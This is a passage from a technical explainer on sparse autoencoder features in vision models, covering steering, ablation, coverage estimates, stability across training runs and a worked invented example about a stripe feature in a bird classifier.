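An intervention can also fail because the feature responds to something other than what its example images suggest. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature for Brazil that was active on the flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. They then looked for a matching feature in DINOv2. The closest one was also active on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

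Han and colleagues describe a feature that seems to respond to an open mouth but also needs eyes and a nose, so they call it "roaring face". They tested such explanations by adding patches of the original image to a blank one, one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when they started with the patches that contributed most to it than when they started with the patches where it was most active. Contributions are therefore the better guide to which parts of a photograph an editor should change.

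Steering a feature can help correct its description if the researcher can see the result. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) steer a feature on the patches where it is most active, then use a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. For one bird feature, the images that activated it most suggested pale tail feathers, a particular tail pose or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which favours the description based on colour.

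To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues had a language model predict which of two new images would activate a feature more. For DINOv3 features on photographs of North American birds, the results were:

| Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% |
| Top images | 66.3% |
| Top images and steered pictures | 68.2% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% |

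The steered pictures helped, but ordinary photographs with low activation helped more and are easier to get. Steering was also unreliable. Patch features had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases when the team measured them again afterwards. The decoder is another source of error because, like the image generators used for feature visualization, it can add details of its own.

Ablation can understate how much a model uses a concept if the feature removed misses some examples of it, because removing the feature can't affect those examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied such misses in a language model. They had another model write ten new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and counted how many also activated it. Among 1,347 features with high readability scores, 82 were active on half of the new texts or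 fewer, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for real examples, so poor imitation did not explain the failures.

### Counting what the readable features cover

Suppose S passes all these tests. It is still one of 7,680 features, and a claim about the model needs to say how many of the others are like it. In an invented survey, the researcher draws 300 features at random from the dictionary and gives each the same readability test. If 210 pass, the share is 70%, and the 95% margin of error is

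$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{300}} \approx 0.05$$

The whole dictionary therefore contains between 5,000 and 5,800 features that would pass. If the researcher had instead picked the 300 features that matter most to the model's answers, the 70% figure would be useful for those features, but it could not be used to estimate how many of the other 7,380 would pass.

The share of features that are readable can differ from the share of the representation they cover, because strong and frequent features count for more. If each decoder column has length 1, a feature's contribution to a patch has squared length $z_k^2$. Suppose 210 of 300 sampled features (70%) are readable and supply 52% of the sample's summed squared activations, and the SAE accounts for 80% of the variation in the layer. Readable features then cover roughly 0.52 × 0.80, or 42%, of the layer. This figure is rough because features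 overlap and a few very strong features can dominate a sample of 300.

Even a complete list of readable features may not be a list of what the model represents. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some features appeared in one example in 16, others in one in 300,000. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%.

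An SAE can miss over nine tenths of the features and still explain most of the variance, partly because some features are much more common than others. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all the activity, while the rarer half supply less than 1%. Training rewards a low average error, and finding rare features barely lowers it, so all four types of SAE mostly found common ones.

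Rarity isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible, but the other three types still found almost none. They had found different directions, which explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

The test assumes that true features exist, point in random directions and occur independently. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. That is plausible but not certain, because features in real images come in related groups, which might help or hinder an SAE. The viewer study of six vision transformers used TopK SAEs, the type that did best in this test. Even so, high explained variance is not evidence that an SAE has found most of the features, and for a bird model the missing ones could include the marks of rare species.

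A researcher can also start from a list of concepts and count how many of them the SAE represents. Kulkarni and colleagues found 96.3% of the Broden concepts among their 65,536 features, but only 55% to 73% of the concepts in two longer lists derived from ImageNet, the dataset they had trained the SAE on.

### Training the SAE again

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on several vision models four times each, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they pair each feature $d_i$ with exactly one feature $d'_{\pi(i)}$ of the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that makes the average cosine as high as possible:

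$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average cosine between matched features from different runs was around 0.5. The second most important feature for recognising a rabbit in one run had no close match in another (the best cosine was 0.58). Fel and colleagues interpret the average, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the features recur in another run and half are new. But the average would also be about 0.5 if every feature's match were 60 degrees away, so the distribution of cosines is more informative than the average.

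One proposed remedy for unstable dictionaries is to allow only decoder directions that are weighted averages of real activations. Its developers reported much more stable dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute that this restriction caused the stability. In the original experiments, every run of the new method began with an identical dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training started. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting points on a language model, the dictionaries converged toward each other more slowly than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between dictionaries was about 0.35 for the new method and 0.17 for the ordinary one.

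They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement. If all the activations share a large average component, directions built from them look alike whatever they represent. In DINOv2, the starting directions had an average cosine of 0.298 with one another, which dropped to about zero after they subtracted the mean. Anyone who reports stability should therefore centre the activations first and vary the starting dictionary.

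Similar directions still don't guarantee similar effects, since two features can add the same direction on different patches. The ablation test by Li deals with this by comparing $\delta$, the change in the model's output after removing a feature, with $\delta'$, the change after removing its partner:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so a partner whose removal has exactly half the effect, in the same direction, only just passes. Li trained five SAEs for each setting and sampled 128 features from each.

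| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

Chance doesn't explain the passes, because no pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or when the second SAE had random decoder directions. But the pass rate also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as the size of the SAE's dictionary. In the setting Li used to develop the test, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% for the dictionary half that size.

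The second SAE may contain the same information but divide it differently. The shared regions of activation space reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* support this to some extent. The same study reports that removing any one unstable feature has little effect, and that stable features carry most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction. Li tested a version of this idea by replacing a feature with a combination of features from the second SAE. This raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 304 to at most 345 in DINOv2's layer 6. The two results are compatible because two sets of features can span the same region of activation space and still be active on different patches. In that case, no simple combination of features from one set reproduces the effect of removing a feature from the other.

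For now, calling a feature "the model's own" requires evidence that it recurs across SAEs. Without it, we can say only that one SAE describes the layer this way. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the list of features a model truly uses. Recurrence isn't proof, since SAEs with the same design and training images can share a bias. It is also unclear whether readable features are more stable than others. Li wanted to check whether matched features keep their names, but the available labels could name fewer than one feature in ten.

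### What an incomplete set of features is good for

A researcher can fix a model's fault without a complete or unique description of the model, as long as some feature exposes the fault and changing that feature helps on new images. For example, CLIP can mistake an object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the picture. Joseph and colleagues found features that respond to writing in images, and suppressing them defended CLIP against such attacks better than earlier methods had. They also improved results on Waterbirds, a test in which the background misleads models about the kind of bird, by suppressing features for land and water. Only 10% to 15% of the features in their dictionaries were steerable, and the repairs didn't depend on the rest.

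This sort of success is easy to verify by checking whether accuracy on new images rises. It would still be a success if another SAE divided writing into three features instead of one. Hypotheses can also be tested without relying on the SAE. If a feature leads someone to suspect that a bird model relies on streambanks, they can test the suspicion with edited photographs.

Finding a feature for streambanks is a reason to look for a fault, but not finding one is little reassurance, because an SAE can miss most of the rarer features. Coverage therefore matters a great deal in an audit that has to certify that a model does not rely on something.

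### The three checks on feature S

The researcher takes 200 photographs of pine siskins that the bird model names correctly and on which S is active. She writes down a prediction before running anything: without S, some answers should change, mostly to the American goldfinch, a close relative with a plain belly. She also picks four other features that respond when an editing model adds stripes to a bird. (All the results are invented.)

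| Change | Answers that change | Of these, to goldfinch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove S | 9 | 7 |
| Remove another feature that is equally active | 2 | 0 |
| Remove S and the four other stripe features | 46 | 38 |
| Remove five other features that are equally active | 8 | 1 |
| Paint out the stripes | 70 | 57 |

The prediction holds, but S alone accounts for little of the effect of stripes. The five features together account for about two thirds of it, so the claim about how the model recognises siskins should be about all five.

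Steering provides the reverse test. S is zero on a goldfinch, so multiplying it would do nothing, and the researcher instead sets it to 8 on the belly patches. The model's answer changes to siskin for 31 of 200 goldfinches, compared with 3 when she takes a step of the same length in a random direction. Neither test rules out the possibility that the streambank activates S, because both show only what the later layers do with S.

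Based on the survey of 300 random features, readable features cover roughly 42% of layer 10. The researcher has tested the effects of only five of them.

Finally, she trains four more SAEs with different starting dictionaries and applies Li's test to S. In three of them, S has a partner that passes, with errors of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.18. In the fourth, the best partner is active only on striped birds and has an error of 0.61. A second feature in that SAE responds to reeds and fences, and removing both features lowers the error to 0.22. The information about stripes therefore recurs in all five SAEs, so it is reasonable to say that the bird model represents stripes. Whether birds and fences share one feature depends on the SAE's training run, so she shouldn't present that grouping as the bird model's own.
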